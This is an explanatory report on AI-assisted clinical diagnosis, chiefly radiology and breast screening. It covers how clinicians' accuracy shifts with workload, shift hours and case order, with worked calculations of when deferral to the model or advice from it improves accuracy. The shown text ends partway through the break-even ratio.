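# AI assistance when clinicians' accuracy changes with workload: measuring it, designing for it and training for it

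## What the model cannot see: the clinician's current state and the clinician's own information

AI-based clinical decision support is software that uses patient data, such as an X-ray image or laboratory values, to give a clinician a finding, a risk score or a recommendation. Most of it is for radiology, which accounted for 723 of the 950 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by June 2024, according to the review *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*. A clinician usually makes the final decision, so the patient's outcome depends on both the clinician and the software. The clinician's accuracy changes with the number of patients waiting, the hours worked and the order of the cases, but developers tend to treat it as constant. The clinician also often has information about the patient that the software never receives.

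### One patient, two hours of the day

*CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (Damar and Yaman, 2026) describes a typical system in the emergency department of a teaching hospital in Mardin, Türkiye. A commercial model scores every chest X-ray from 1 to 100 for each of eight findings, and a score above 50 counts as positive. One of the findings is pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall that can make the lung collapse. The emergency doctors get the result in their image viewer, typically four minutes after the exposure. The model gave a pneumothorax score of 91 to the X-ray of a 25-year-old man who was short of breath, and a CT scan showed that the model was right. An emergency specialist who later read the X-ray for the study, with no other information, called it clear.

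Suppose this man arrives at ten in the morning, when three people are waiting. The doctor listens to his chest, hears less air moving on one side, asks when the pain began, studies the film and then opens the model's result. If he arrives at the end of the afternoon instead, the waiting room is full and the same doctor has been on shift for nine hours. The doctor has only a few seconds between interruptions to look at the film. The model's score is 91 both times, because the image file doesn't record how busy the waiting room is. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that a model's output does not vary for a fixed input, while human reasoning degrades with fatigue, interruption and heavy caseloads.

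The model also lacks information the clinician gathers at the bedside. Kim, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of deep learning-based assistive technology use on chest radiograph interpretation*, tested a similar product whose only input was the radiograph. The seven emergency physicians in their test also had the patient's age, sex, main complaint, vital signs, laboratory results and any earlier films. A doctor on duty may also know how the patient looked on the way in, what the ambulance crew reported and whether the breath sounds were equal. Some models take in parts of the medical record, but they still lack whatever nobody recorded.

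Two terms describe what the model cannot see. *Load* is the amount of work facing a clinician at a given time, such as patients waiting, cases per hour or cases read so far in the shift. *Side information* is anything the clinician knows about a case that is not among the model's inputs. Researchers also call it contextual information, private information or unobservables.

### Counting right and wrong answers

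Damar and Yaman compared the model with the specialist on 920 patients who had both a chest X-ray and a CT scan within four hours, taking the CT report as the truth. Sixty-five patients had a pneumothorax and 855 did not.

| Reader | Pneumothorax found | Pneumothorax missed | Correctly cleared | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 59 | 6 | 853 | 2 |
| Doctor | 33 | 32 | 832 | 23 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the condition whom the reader finds. The model found 59 of 65 (91%) and the doctor found 33 (51%). *Specificity* is the share of patients without the condition whom the reader clears. The model cleared 853 of 855 (99.8%) and the doctor cleared 832 (97.3%). *Accuracy* is the share of all answers that are right, which was 99.1% for the model and 94.0% for the doctor. When the condition is uncommon, accuracy overstates how well a reader performs. A reader who called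 all 920 films clear would score 92.9% without finding any of the patients who had the condition. The doctor's 32 misses should be interpreted with some caution, because a small pneumothorax can be plain on CT and invisible on an X-ray.

Sensitivity and specificity depend on where the reader sets the cut-off, but the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose two patients with a pneumothorax score 91 and 40, and three patients without one score 55, 30 and 10. Pairing each patient who has a pneumothorax with each who does not gives six pairs. The patient with the pneumothorax has the higher score in five of them,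 so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. With the cut-off at 50, the model detects one of the two pneumothoraces and correctly clears two of the three other patients. Lowering the cut-off to 35 means it detects both and still clears two, while the AUROC remains 0.83.

Doctors also have these two properties. *Discrimination* is how well a doctor tells diseased from healthy cases, and the *decision threshold* is how much suspicion the doctor needs before acting. A tired doctor's discrimination may get worse, or the doctor may lower the threshold and call every doubtful film positive to be safe. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity without any loss of discrimination.

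### Who makes the final decision

The Mardin department uses *advice*, in which the model shows its output and the clinician decides. The output may appear from the start, which radiologists call concurrent reading, or only after the clinician has formed an opinion.

*Deferral* takes the choice away from the individual doctor. A system sends each case to either the model or a clinician, and the recipient alone makes the final decision. Breast screening has the clearest examples. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) describes a design in which the model clears the mammograms it scores as confidently normal, recalls the women whose images it scores as confidently abnormal, and leaves the rest to a radiologist. The share of cases that the model decides without a clinician is its *coverage*. Sossavi and colleagues found that coverage ranged from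 20% to 70% in schemes where the model only clears low-risk images.

The term *second reader* covers arrangements that differ in who makes the decision. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance for makers of radiology detection software, uses it to mean that a clinician reads the image unaided, then sees the model's marks and may revise the reading. The clinician makes the decision and treats the marks as advice. In European breast screening, where two radiologists traditionally read every mammogram, the model replaces one of them and provides a separate reading. If the two readings differ, another radiologist or a consensus meeting decides. This was the most common arrangement among the 13 studies, covering 1.03 million screens, that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed. A simpler variant replaces this arbitration with a rule that the woman is recalled if either reading is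 positive.

### Complementarity and reliance

Doctors are usually paired with a model in the hope of *complementarity*, meaning that the pair performs better than either alone. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, write this as two inequalities, which require the final decision to be right more often than the human's own judgment and more often than the model's. Complementarity is a property of a whole set of cases. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that nobody can observe it until the true diagnoses are known, after the decisions have been made.

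In Mardin, the doctor and the model missed different findings, so together they could in principle do better than either alone. Of the 65 pneumothoraces, both found 28, only the model found 31, only the doctor found 5, and both missed one. Of the 153 cases of atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue, only the doctor found 38. But different errors are not enough to make the pair more accurate. Damar and Yaman simulated a rule that accepts a finding if either reader reports it. Across all eight findings, sensitivity rose to 90.0%, from 73.0% for the model alone, while specificity fell from 97.0% to 90.0%. The opposite rule, which requires both readers to report the finding, cut sensitivity to 45.0%. Under either rule, about 90% of judgments were correct, compared with 93.0% for the model alone, so neither achieves complementarity on accuracy. A hospital might still prefer the first rule,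 since a missed pneumothorax does more harm than an unnecessary second look.

There is nobody who can tell, film by film, which reader to believe. Campagner and colleagues show formally that a pair beats both its members only if one of them can recognise and correct the other's errors. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a man whose broken leg overturns an otherwise sound statistical prediction that he will go to the cinema. In the emergency department, unequal breath sounds can likewise give the clinician a reason to overrule the model, which does not have that information.

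*Reliance* is how often clinicians follow the model's advice. *Over-reliance* is following it when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting it when it is right. (Campagner and colleagues sort the outcomes into eight patterns and call under-reliance "detrimental self-reliance".) Counting acceptances and rejections works well enough for a yes-or-no question about one film, but Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, object that clinical decisions are rarely so simple. A doctor may disbelieve the model's flag and order a CT scan anyway, and a wrong suggestion may still help by leading to a useful test.

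### Load and side information are different problems

A deferral system should send a case to the doctor when the doctor's chance of being right, given the image, is at least as high as the model's. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) write the doctor's chance as P(m = y | x), where x is the image, m the doctor's answer and y the truth. They add a time index, Pₜ(m = y | x), because the same doctor's accuracy on the same kind of image varies during the day. The model's chance needs no time index as long as the patients and the software stay the same. *Drift in human accuracy* is change over time in how often the same clinician is right on comparable cases. Mou and colleagues imagine a radiologist whose accuracy falls during the morning and recovers after lunch. They also cite a workshop study of 197 radiologists in which specificity fell from 82.74% in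 the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning.

Side information is what the clinician knows about a case that x leaves out, and it doesn't depend on the time of day. Suppose ten films look alike to the model, but eight show a pneumothorax and two show a skin fold that imitates one. The model has to treat all ten the same way, so the best it can do is call them all positive and be right eight times. A doctor who has listened to both lungs can pick out the skin folds. Say the doctor is right nine times out of ten when the department is quiet and seven times out of ten when it is full. Side information lets the doctor beat the model on these films, but under heavy load the doctor loses that advantage. If a test pooled the two periods equally, the doctor would score eight out of ten, the same as the model, and the hospital would conclude that it makes no difference who reads the films.

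Load changes a clinician's accuracy from hour to hour, while side information affects which cases the clinician judges better than the model. The two can interact, since a rushed doctor may skip the examination that would have supplied the side information, but they need separate measurements. Comparing the same clinician's accuracy on similar cases at different levels of load measures the first. For side information, the test is whether the clinician's judgment predicts the outcome among patients to whom the model gave the same score. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied a test of this second kind to chest X-rays, with cardiac blood tests as the outcome. Radiologists' written reports added information to all five models tested, and each model added information to the reports. However, some of what the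 reports added may come from better reading of the image rather than knowledge of the patient.

The distinction also affects whether to combine human and machine judgments on every case or assign each case to one or the other. In simulations for *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022), combining them on every case mattered less when the human and machine shared few inputs, and assigning each case to one of them became more sensible. The simulations used synthetic data and simple linear models, so the result is only a hint about emergency departments.

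### Why ordinary tests miss both

Most testing leaves out the clinician. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* reports that, of 717 radiology devices with public FDA documents, 56 (8%) were tested with a human in the loop and 33 (5%) were tested prospectively. A model's score on its own is a poor guide to how well a clinician will perform with it. Sánchez recounts a randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4, now an old model, in which the model alone scored 92%, physicians with access to it scored 76%, and physicians without it scored 74%.

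When developers do involve clinicians, they usually run a multi-reader study, in which a group of readers interprets a set of cases with and without the software, often in two sessions at least four weeks apart. The FDA guidance acknowledges that the clinical environment is hard to duplicate in a laboratory, and that readers may behave differently when no patient's care depends on their answers. It lists six potential sources of bias, including unrepresentative cases and memory of an earlier reading, but not workload or fatigue.

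In Damar and Yaman's emergency study, the specialist read anonymised films in random order with no history, laboratory values or earlier images, and they acknowledge that this may underestimate real performance. Kim and colleagues' emergency study gave physicians the history but set no time limit. With the model's help, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.7% to 76.4% and their AUROC from 0.751 to 0.801. In a full department the gain might be larger, because physicians make more mistakes for the model to catch, or smaller, because they have less time to weigh its output against the film.

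Even large studies inside a working service can rest on the same assumption. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) assessed 17 ways of using one AI tool in a Scottish screening service with 10,889 women. Their main design would cut the radiologists' reading work by up to 31%, but part of the assessment was a simulation that, they write, "implicitly assumes that changes in workload do not affect reader performance".

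In a department like the one in Mardin, the first step is to measure how the doctors' accuracy changes with workload, and for which patients their own information makes them more accurate than the model. The hospital can then calculate how much the model helps when the department is quiet and when it is crowded, and decide how to divide cases between doctors and the model. Training comes after that, because doctors need to learn when to rely on the model within the arrangement they will use. Then the hospital has to test doctors and the model together on a day when the waiting room is full.

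## Measuring how clinicians' accuracy changes with load, hours and case order

Published error rates for radiologists differ more than a hundredfold. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that senior radiologists at a Shanghai hospital corrected 23.4% of 8,338 emergency reports by junior colleagues. In *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* (Huhtanen, Nyman and colleagues, 2023), two specialists in Finland re-read 1,006 trauma radiographs and found 67 missed findings and 32 false ones, an error rate of about 10%. *Daytime, evening, and overnight* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2023) covers a practice that reads images remotely for other hospitals. The practice's major discrepancy rate for radiographs, ultrasound and CT was 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight.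 The readers and cases differ between studies, but much of the gap probably comes from how each group looked for errors.

A hospital that wants to know whether its clinicians' accuracy changes has to decide what counts as load and how to identify wrong readings before it looks at any results.

### Measures of load

*Position in the session* is the number of cases a reader has completed since the last break. It is easy to extract because reporting software records the time of each decision, and a long gap between decisions suggests a break. However, the reader may have spent that gap in a meeting rather than resting, and the measure leaves out what the reader did before the session.

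*Hours on shift* captures tiredness that builds over a day. But if everyone starts at eight, the ninth hour is always late afternoon, so a hospital can't separate the effect of long hours from the effects of the body's daily rhythm or the kind of patient who arrives at five. Staggered starts help because the hospital can then compare doctors in their second and ninth hours at the same time of day.

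The number of cases completed per hour depends partly on the reader's own pace. Easy films go quickly, so an hour with many completed cases may have been an easy hour. The number of new cases arriving per clinician on duty is a better measure of load. Averaging also hides differences in load between days. In *Workload as a predictor of radiographer preliminary image evaluation accuracy*, Brown, Burck and Neep (2024) gave each hour of the day its average number of X-ray examinations over a year at Logan Hospital in Queensland, so a busy three o'clock and a quiet one got the same value. They also didn't adjust the load figure for staffing, which was one radiographer at night, two by day and three in the evening.

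*Patients waiting* is the measure of load closest to what an emergency doctor experiences, and a hospital can reconstruct it from arrival and departure times. It doesn't account for how ill the patients are. A slow clinician can also cause a long queue, so it is useful to record how many patients were waiting when the clinician's shift began as well.

Measures of workload and fatigue can move in opposite directions. On the Shanghai night shift, the junior radiologists handled 30.1 reports an hour before 2 a.m. and 10.3 an hour afterwards, so their workload was lighter when, judging by the clock, they were most tired.

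### Deciding which readings were wrong

A later diagnosis is the strongest standard of truth. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, an analysis of English breast screening, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) counted a cancer as missed if symptoms led to a diagnosis within three years of a clear screen. This standard requires a long wait, and some of those cancers will have grown after the screen. Also, only women whom the readers recall get further tests, so a slow-growing cancer in a woman who is not recalled can go uncounted.

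A blind second reading gives an answer in weeks. In the Finnish study, the two specialists re-read both the films the first reader had called normal and those called abnormal, without knowing the first report's conclusions. The method takes a lot of specialist time. Second readers also look at the same image as the first reader, so they cannot find a pneumothorax that only a CT scan would show.

Quality assurance databases cost less because they collect errors that colleagues have already noticed. They omit errors that nobody noticed, which may be why the remote-reading practice had such a low error rate.

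The easiest data to collect are the edits that senior doctors make to a junior's draft, which every teaching hospital already stores, but edits are a poor measure of errors. In the Shanghai data, the correction rate fell from 28.9% in the first three hours of the day shift to 22.2% in the rest of it, and from 22.9% to 19.0% across the night shift. The juniors may have warmed up or had more time for each case. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that the seniors may have tired and reviewed less rigorously, so the falling correction rate could hide a rise in errors.

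A larger analysis that they cite suggests the opposite. It compared 117,402 draft reports by radiology residents (doctors in specialist training) with the versions their seniors signed. The measure was the Jaccard coefficient, the number of different words the two texts share divided by the number of different words in both together, so 1 means no edits. On Fridays the average fell from 0.85 at eight in the morning to 0.69 at five in the afternoon, with a temporary rise after lunch. But the coefficient counts all words equally. Changing "no fracture seen" to "no evidence of fracture" scores 0.40, because the texts share two of five words. Changing "fracture of the left wrist" to "fracture of the right wrist" scores 0.67, although only this second edit corrects a mistake. The residents' drafts needed more rewriting as the day went on, which suggests that their accuracy may have fallen, but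 the coefficient can't show how many findings they missed.

### Evidence that accuracy falls

The cleanest design gives the same readers the same cases twice. In *Long radiology workdays reduce detection and accommodation accuracy* (2010), Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues had 40 radiologists and residents read 60 bone examinations, half with a fracture, once before work and once after a day of clinical reading. Average AUROC fell from 0.885 to 0.852. The decline was greater among the residents, according to the review *Error and discrepancy in radiology*.

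Follow-up experiments, summarised in *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019), gave mixed results. When 44 readers looked for lung nodules on CT, the residents' accuracy fell from 79% to 75% over the day, but the senior radiologists' accuracy did not change significantly. Twenty radiologists who had just worked eight hours were as accurate at finding major fractures on CT as 20 rested colleagues from earlier experiments (AUROC 0.945 and 0.944). Night work had a much larger effect. Twelve radiologists reading bone films scored 0.926 after a day shift and 0.806 after an overnight shift. Their time per case also rose from 24.8 to 35.9 seconds, as noted in *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* (Aquino, Shah and Kaplan, 2025).

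Accuracy can also change within a single sitting. Psychologists call a decline in detection with time on task the *vigilance decrement*. The first evidence came from radar operators in the Second World War, who began to miss submarines after about half an hour. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) looked for this decline by reanalysing six older reader studies by case order. Over 100 chest CT scans, sensitivity fell by 41 percentage points. Over 100 chest X-rays, it fell by 8 points. Over 60 bone films, sensitivity barely changed and specificity rose by 27 points. In sessions of only 27 mammograms, both improved. The CT figure comes from an experiment that fixed the scrolling speed, so readers could not spend longer on a doubtful scan. Most of the studies also used only a few different case orders, so some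 of the change may be due to where the hard cases fell in the order.

Clinicians in laboratory studies know that no patient depends on their readings, and half their cases may be abnormal. Studies in working departments avoid both problems but have others. Alexander Ruutiainen and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania compared 8,062 overnight reports by ten residents with the final versions. The rate of major discrepancies was about 1% for most of the 12-hour shift and 2% in its last two hours. However, the doubling depends on only about 23 reports, because there were 79 major discrepancies in all and 29% of them fell in those two hours, according to Health Imaging's *Sleepy docs make for sloppy reports*.

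The department then shortened the shift from 12 hours to 10. Itri, Ruutiainen and Scanlon (2011), in *Reducing the Impact of Fatigue on Resident Major Discrepancy Rate*, found that the major discrepancy rate for CT fell from 2.2% to 1.1%. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the department could have contributed. A smaller peak of 1.7% remained in the last two hours of the new shift, which suggests that the eleventh and twelfth hours were not the whole problem. Something else about the end of a shift may matter, such as the rush to clear the list before handover.

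*Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy* (2018), by Tarek Hanna and colleagues, is the largest study of this kind. It matched one year's major discrepancies among 2.9 million examinations at a remote-reading practice to the shifts of the radiologists responsible. Discrepancies were more common in longer and busier shifts, and occurred an average of 8.97 hours into the shift. Shifts with an error averaged 13 examinations an hour, compared with 11 for shifts without one. This difference overstates the link between workload and errors, because a shift with more examinations has more chances to contain an error even if the risk per examination is constant.

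Errors per thousand examinations are a fairer measure. In a neuroradiology department whose results Wu and colleagues cite, the rate was 1.59 per thousand on shifts of up to 26 studies and 2.58 on shifts with more. The researchers chose 26 as the cutoff because it split their data best, which tends to exaggerate the difference. Even at face value, the difference is about one more error per thousand studies.

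### A million mammograms

The strongest evidence against a general decline comes from English breast screening. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed time-stamped decisions by 360 readers on 1,069,566 women. Screening detected cancer in 8,761 of these women. The researchers defined a break as 20 minutes without a decision and followed each reader for up to 200 cases after a break.

Cancer detection did not change significantly. The recall rate, the share of women the reader wanted back for more tests, fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.99% at the 40th case and 3.24% at the 200th. Average reading time fell from 73.7 to 55.1 seconds. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the highest and lowest recall rates is 28,400 women, nearly all of whom would not have had cancer.

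The data came from a randomised trial that let the researchers rule out differences between women early and late in a list as the cause of the pattern. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2014) describe the design in *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*. For half of the batches, the trial software gave the two screening readers the cases in opposite orders. Recall fell through the list for both readers. If differences between the women had caused the pattern, recall should have risen for one reader.

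The trial tested whether two readers would catch more cancers if one of them read the batch in reverse order. If readers become less accurate towards the end of a batch, two who work in the same order will be less accurate on the same women. Reversing the order made no difference to detection (odds ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.06). However, the typical batch held only 35 women, so the trial tested short sessions. The later analysis joined consecutive batches to study long ones.

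Detection may have fallen as the number of cases read increased. The odds ratio for finding a cancer was 0.998 for every five further cases (interval 0.994 to 1.0008), which compounds to 0.96 over 100 cases (interval 0.89 to 1.02). The best estimate is therefore that the odds of finding a cancer fell by about 4% over 100 cases, but the data are compatible with anything from an 11% fall to a 2% rise.

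Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2,937,312 readings from the Norwegian programme and found that both true and false positives became rarer through a batch. Over the first 100 cases, correct recalls fell by 0.2 per thousand women (5% of the starting level) and false alarms fell by 10 per thousand (19%). The 5% fall lies well inside the English interval, so the two studies may have found the same effect and differ mainly in whether the small fall in cancers detected reached statistical significance, although readers often take them to disagree.

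### A stricter threshold or weaker discrimination

Signal detection theory helps to explain what happened in both countries. It supposes that every image produces some amount of suspicion in the reader. Diseased images produce more on average, but the two ranges overlap, and the reader calls an image positive when suspicion passes a threshold. Discrimination, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them, and a higher c means that the reader needs more suspicion before acting. Both follow from sensitivity and specificity:

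d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(1 − specificity)

c = −½ × [z(sensitivity) + z(1 − specificity)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Suppose a doctor reads 1,000 films, of which 100 show disease. Late in the shift, the doctor finds 69% of the diseased films instead of 84%. This drop can happen in two different ways.

| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed, of 100 | False alarms, of 900 | Accuracy | d′ | c |
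|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 84% | 84% | 16 | 143 | 84% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Late, stricter threshold | 69% | 93% | 31 | 60 | 91% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Late, weaker discrimination | 69% | 69% | 31 | 278 | 69% | 1.0 | 0 |

For the stricter reader, z(0.69) is 0.5 and z(0.07) is −1.5, so d′ is still 2.0 but c has risen to 0.5. A hospital could not tell the two late readers apart if it tracked only missed disease. If it tracked only accuracy, it would conclude that the stricter reader had improved, although that reader misses nearly twice as many patients as at the start of the shift.

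In England, d′ stayed roughly level through the session while c rose. When readers start out lenient, a stricter threshold can miss very few extra cancers, because the women they stop recalling have the faintest signs and few of them have cancer. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that Norwegian readers start from a threshold where the same shift misses more cancers, though they note that the two populations and screening intervals differ. Norwegian readers also spend less time on each case, and the Norwegian analysis attributed 17% of the fall in correct recalls to faster reading.

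One explanation for a shift in threshold is the prevalence effect. After a long run of normal images, people expect the next one to be normal, so they stop searching sooner and demand more evidence before calling it abnormal. Time of day may have a similar influence. *Time of day and mammographic reader performance* reports that in a population-based screening programme, predicted sensitivity fell gradually through the day while specificity rose.

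A shifted threshold and a drop in discrimination need different remedies. A reader whose threshold has shifted can still tell diseased images from healthy ones, so feedback on recall rates or an agreed standard for recall can move the threshold back, if the hospital wants that. Compulsory breaks could do harm in this case, because in England the recall rate rose again after each break, to 4.7% after 20 minutes or more and to 5% at the start of a working day, with no significant gain in cancers found. If a reader's discrimination has dropped, advice to be more careful reduces misses only by adding false alarms. That reader needs rest, a shorter shift, a second opinion or easier work.

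The formulas assume that suspicion varies as much among diseased images as among healthy ones. If it doesn't, a change of threshold alone will alter d′. To avoid this, the hospital can collect a graded suspicion score for each case, plot the whole ROC curve for early and late cases, and compare the areas under the two curves. *Sequential reading effects in Dutch screening mammography* (2020) used this method during routine work. Ten radiologists entered time-stamped scores for 3,510 cases on a separate device, alongside their normal reports.

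### Studies that found no link

Several studies found no significant connection between accuracy and shift or workload. At Logan Hospital, radiographers add a brief comment to the X-rays they take, and Brown and colleagues checked 1,152 of these comments against the radiologist's report. Accuracy did not fall significantly as hourly workload rose (P = 0.136), though it was below 85% in every hour that averaged more than seven examinations. In the Finnish study, errors were no more common at night than in the morning or evening (P = 0.57). Aquino and colleagues describe a study of paediatric radiologists in which the rate of errors submitted for peer learning was lowest between 10 pm and 7 am, when each radiologist had the most examinations per hour.

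The first two studies are too small to settle much. Each hourly figure at Logan came from 48 comments, so an accuracy of 85% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. The Logan study also counted missing comments against accuracy, so a radiographer who was too busy to comment lowered the figure without misreading a film. The Finnish study had the best reference standard of the three but only 99 errors across three shifts. The paediatric result is harder to dismiss, and it may mean that people who choose night work are good at it.

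No hospital sees enough patients with a rare disease to measure a change in accuracy. The English trial needed 1.1 million women to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 7.8 to 8.3 cancers per thousand. Changes are easier to measure for more common findings. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, detecting a fall in sensitivity from 85% to 75% takes about 250 patients with the condition at each level of load. At the Mardin rate of 65 pneumothoraces in 920 patients, this would require about 3,500 films at each level.

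### What else changes when load changes

The difficulty of cases varies through the day. Among the abnormal Finnish radiographs, the share with only subtle findings peaked at 44% between 3 and 4 p.m. The Shanghai radiologists read almost only CT scans late at night. Comparing accuracy by hour without accounting for these differences would wrongly attribute their effects to the reader. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe a similar problem in the British dispute over higher death rates among patients admitted at weekends. Those rates were used to argue for seven-day working, even though weekend patients were sicker on arrival.

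Clinicians also choose when to stop. If tired readers take a break and alert ones carry on, the 200th case in a session is always read by someone who felt able to continue. The English researchers saw the same fall in recall when they repeated their analysis within sessions of a given minimum length, so the pattern doesn't come from mixing quick readers with slow ones. But no analysis of this kind can show what would have happened if the readers who stopped had been made to go on. The result applies to people who set their own pace, which an emergency doctor with a full waiting room cannot do.

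Staffing also changes, with residents often covering the night and specialists working by day, so a hospital should compare each clinician's accuracy with their own accuracy at other times. Averaging these comparisons can still hide differences between clinicians. In a study of body CT that Wu and colleagues cite, 22 of 32 radiologists made more errors at night than by day and 10 did not. Readers may also put difficult cases aside for later, which can lower accuracy at the end of a session because the cases are harder. The software in the English trial recorded which cases were put aside, and excluding them did not change the result.

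A change in accuracy during one task is weak evidence of how accuracy will change during another. In the breast MRI study *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)*, readers' overall accuracy tended to worsen after 50 scans in a batch, whereas English mammogram readers' false alarms were still falling at that point. The same caution applies to the simulated fatigue curves that researchers use to test deferral systems.

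### A minimal procedure for a hospital

A single department can do a useful version of this with its own records. Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012), in *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, used four years of routine time stamps from one screening centre, with seven readers and over 170,000 cases, and found that recall was higher in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. That audit measured recall only. Adding a standard of truth takes more work:

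1. Choose one finding that is common and matters, such as fracture on limb X-rays, and one standard of truth. Where no later scan or diagnosis exists for most patients, use two specialists who read blind.
2. Make sure the readings are unaided. If the AI system is already running, use reports from before its installation, or have clinicians record an opinion before the result appears.
3. For each reading, extract the clinician, the time, hours since the start of the shift, cases since the last 20-minute gap, and the number of patients waiting per clinician on duty.
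4. Define "quiet" and "busy" before looking at any results, for example as the lowest and highest third of patients waiting.
5. Sample the same number of quiet and busy readings from each clinician, matched for type of examination, patient's age and, where possible, time of day. Include films that the clinician called normal, since the misses are among them. If the specialists re-read only one in ten of those, count each miss ten times.
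6. Give the specialists the films in random order, without the original report or the time. Repeat a few films to see how often the specialists disagree with themselves.
7. Calculate sensitivity, specificity, d′ and c for quiet and busy periods, and the difference within each clinician. A change in c with a steady d′ means the threshold moved.
8. Report the confidence interval with the estimate. If busy periods lower sensitivity by 4 points and the interval runs from a fall of 11 to a rise of 3, the hospital has not shown that its doctors are steady, and it should plan for the 11 as well as the 4.

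If the records contain too few cases, a small experiment like Krupinski's can supplement them. In it, ten clinicians read the same 60 films twice, several weeks apart, once at the start of a quiet shift and once at the end of a busy one. Half of them do the busy session first so that memory of the films does not favour either condition.

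## Calculating what AI assistance is worth at each level of load

To calculate what a model would add in quiet and busy periods, a hospital needs to know its clinicians' accuracy in each period and the model's accuracy. If the clinicians make the final decision, it also needs to know how often they change their minds when the model disagrees.

### Choosing who decides at each level of load

Suppose a clinician is right on 92% of cases when fresh and 80% when overloaded, with half the cases in each state, and a model is right on 86% in both states. The clinician's average is also 86%, so a hospital that uses either one for all cases gets 140 errors per 1,000. If the clinician decides when fresh and the model decides when the clinician is overloaded, accuracy is (92% + 86%) / 2 = 89%. That is 110 errors per 1,000, 30 fewer than with either one alone.

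This gain exists only because the clinician is better than the model at one level of load and worse at the other. If overload reduced the clinician's accuracy only to 88%, the clinician should decide every case. The gain also depends on the share of cases that arrive during overload. If only a quarter do, having the clinician decide every case is the better fixed choice and averages 89%, while switching averages 90.5%, a gain of 1.5 percentage points.

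The hospital also has to recognise overload when it happens. In this example, sending a case to the wrong decider lowers its chance of a correct answer by 6 points. If the hospital's measure of load misclassifies one case in five, accuracy falls from 89% to 87.8%, and the gain shrinks from 3 points to 1.8.

### What advice adds

With advice, the clinician still decides every case, so the calculation has to include how the clinician responds to the model. Suppose the overloaded clinician and the model judge the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases, with accuracies of 80% and 86%, and their errors are independent, meaning that an error by one doesn't change the chance of an error by the other. Both are right on 688 cases (0.80 × 0.86 × 1,000), only the clinician is right on 112, only the model is right on 172, and both are wrong on 28.

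Assume that the clinician changes an answer only when the model disagrees. A yes-or-no question has two possible answers, so whenever they disagree, one of them is right. Let s_r be the chance that the clinician switches when the model's advice is right, and s_w the chance of switching when it is wrong. If h is the clinician's accuracy alone, then:

team accuracy = h − P(human right, model wrong) × s_w + P(human wrong, model right) × s_r

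With s_r = 0.5 and s_w = 0.2, the overloaded clinician corrects 86 of the 172 errors and changes about 22 of the 112 right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy rises by 6.4 points, to 86.4%. The fresh clinician makes fewer errors that the model can correct (69 per 1,000) and has more right answers that it can change to wrong ones (129), so the same values of s_r and s_w add only 0.9 points.

| How the clinician responds to disagreement | s_r | s_w | Gain when fresh | Gain when overloaded |
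|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches selectively | 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.9 | +6.4 |
| Switches indiscriminately | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 | +3.0 |
| Mostly ignores the advice | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0 | +1.2 |
| Always follows the advice | 1 | 1 | −6.0 | +6.0 |

The gain of 6.4 points depends on an overloaded clinician weighing advice as carefully as a fresh one. It falls to 3.0 points if overload makes the clinician switch indiscriminately, and to 1.2 points if overload makes the clinician mostly ignore the advice. Whether load changes reliance in either way is a separate empirical question.

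The hospital's best arrangement depends on whether the clinician still switches selectively under overload. A clinician who switches selectively at both levels of load averages 89.6% accuracy with advice, slightly better than the 89% from letting the model decide the overload cases. If the same clinician switches indiscriminately under overload, the average drops to 87.9%, and the hospital would do better to let the model decide those cases.

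### The break-even ratio

Advice raises accuracy when the clinician corrects more answers than the clinician spoils. Rearranging the formula gives the condition:

s_r / s_w > P(human right, model wrong) / P(human wrong, model right)

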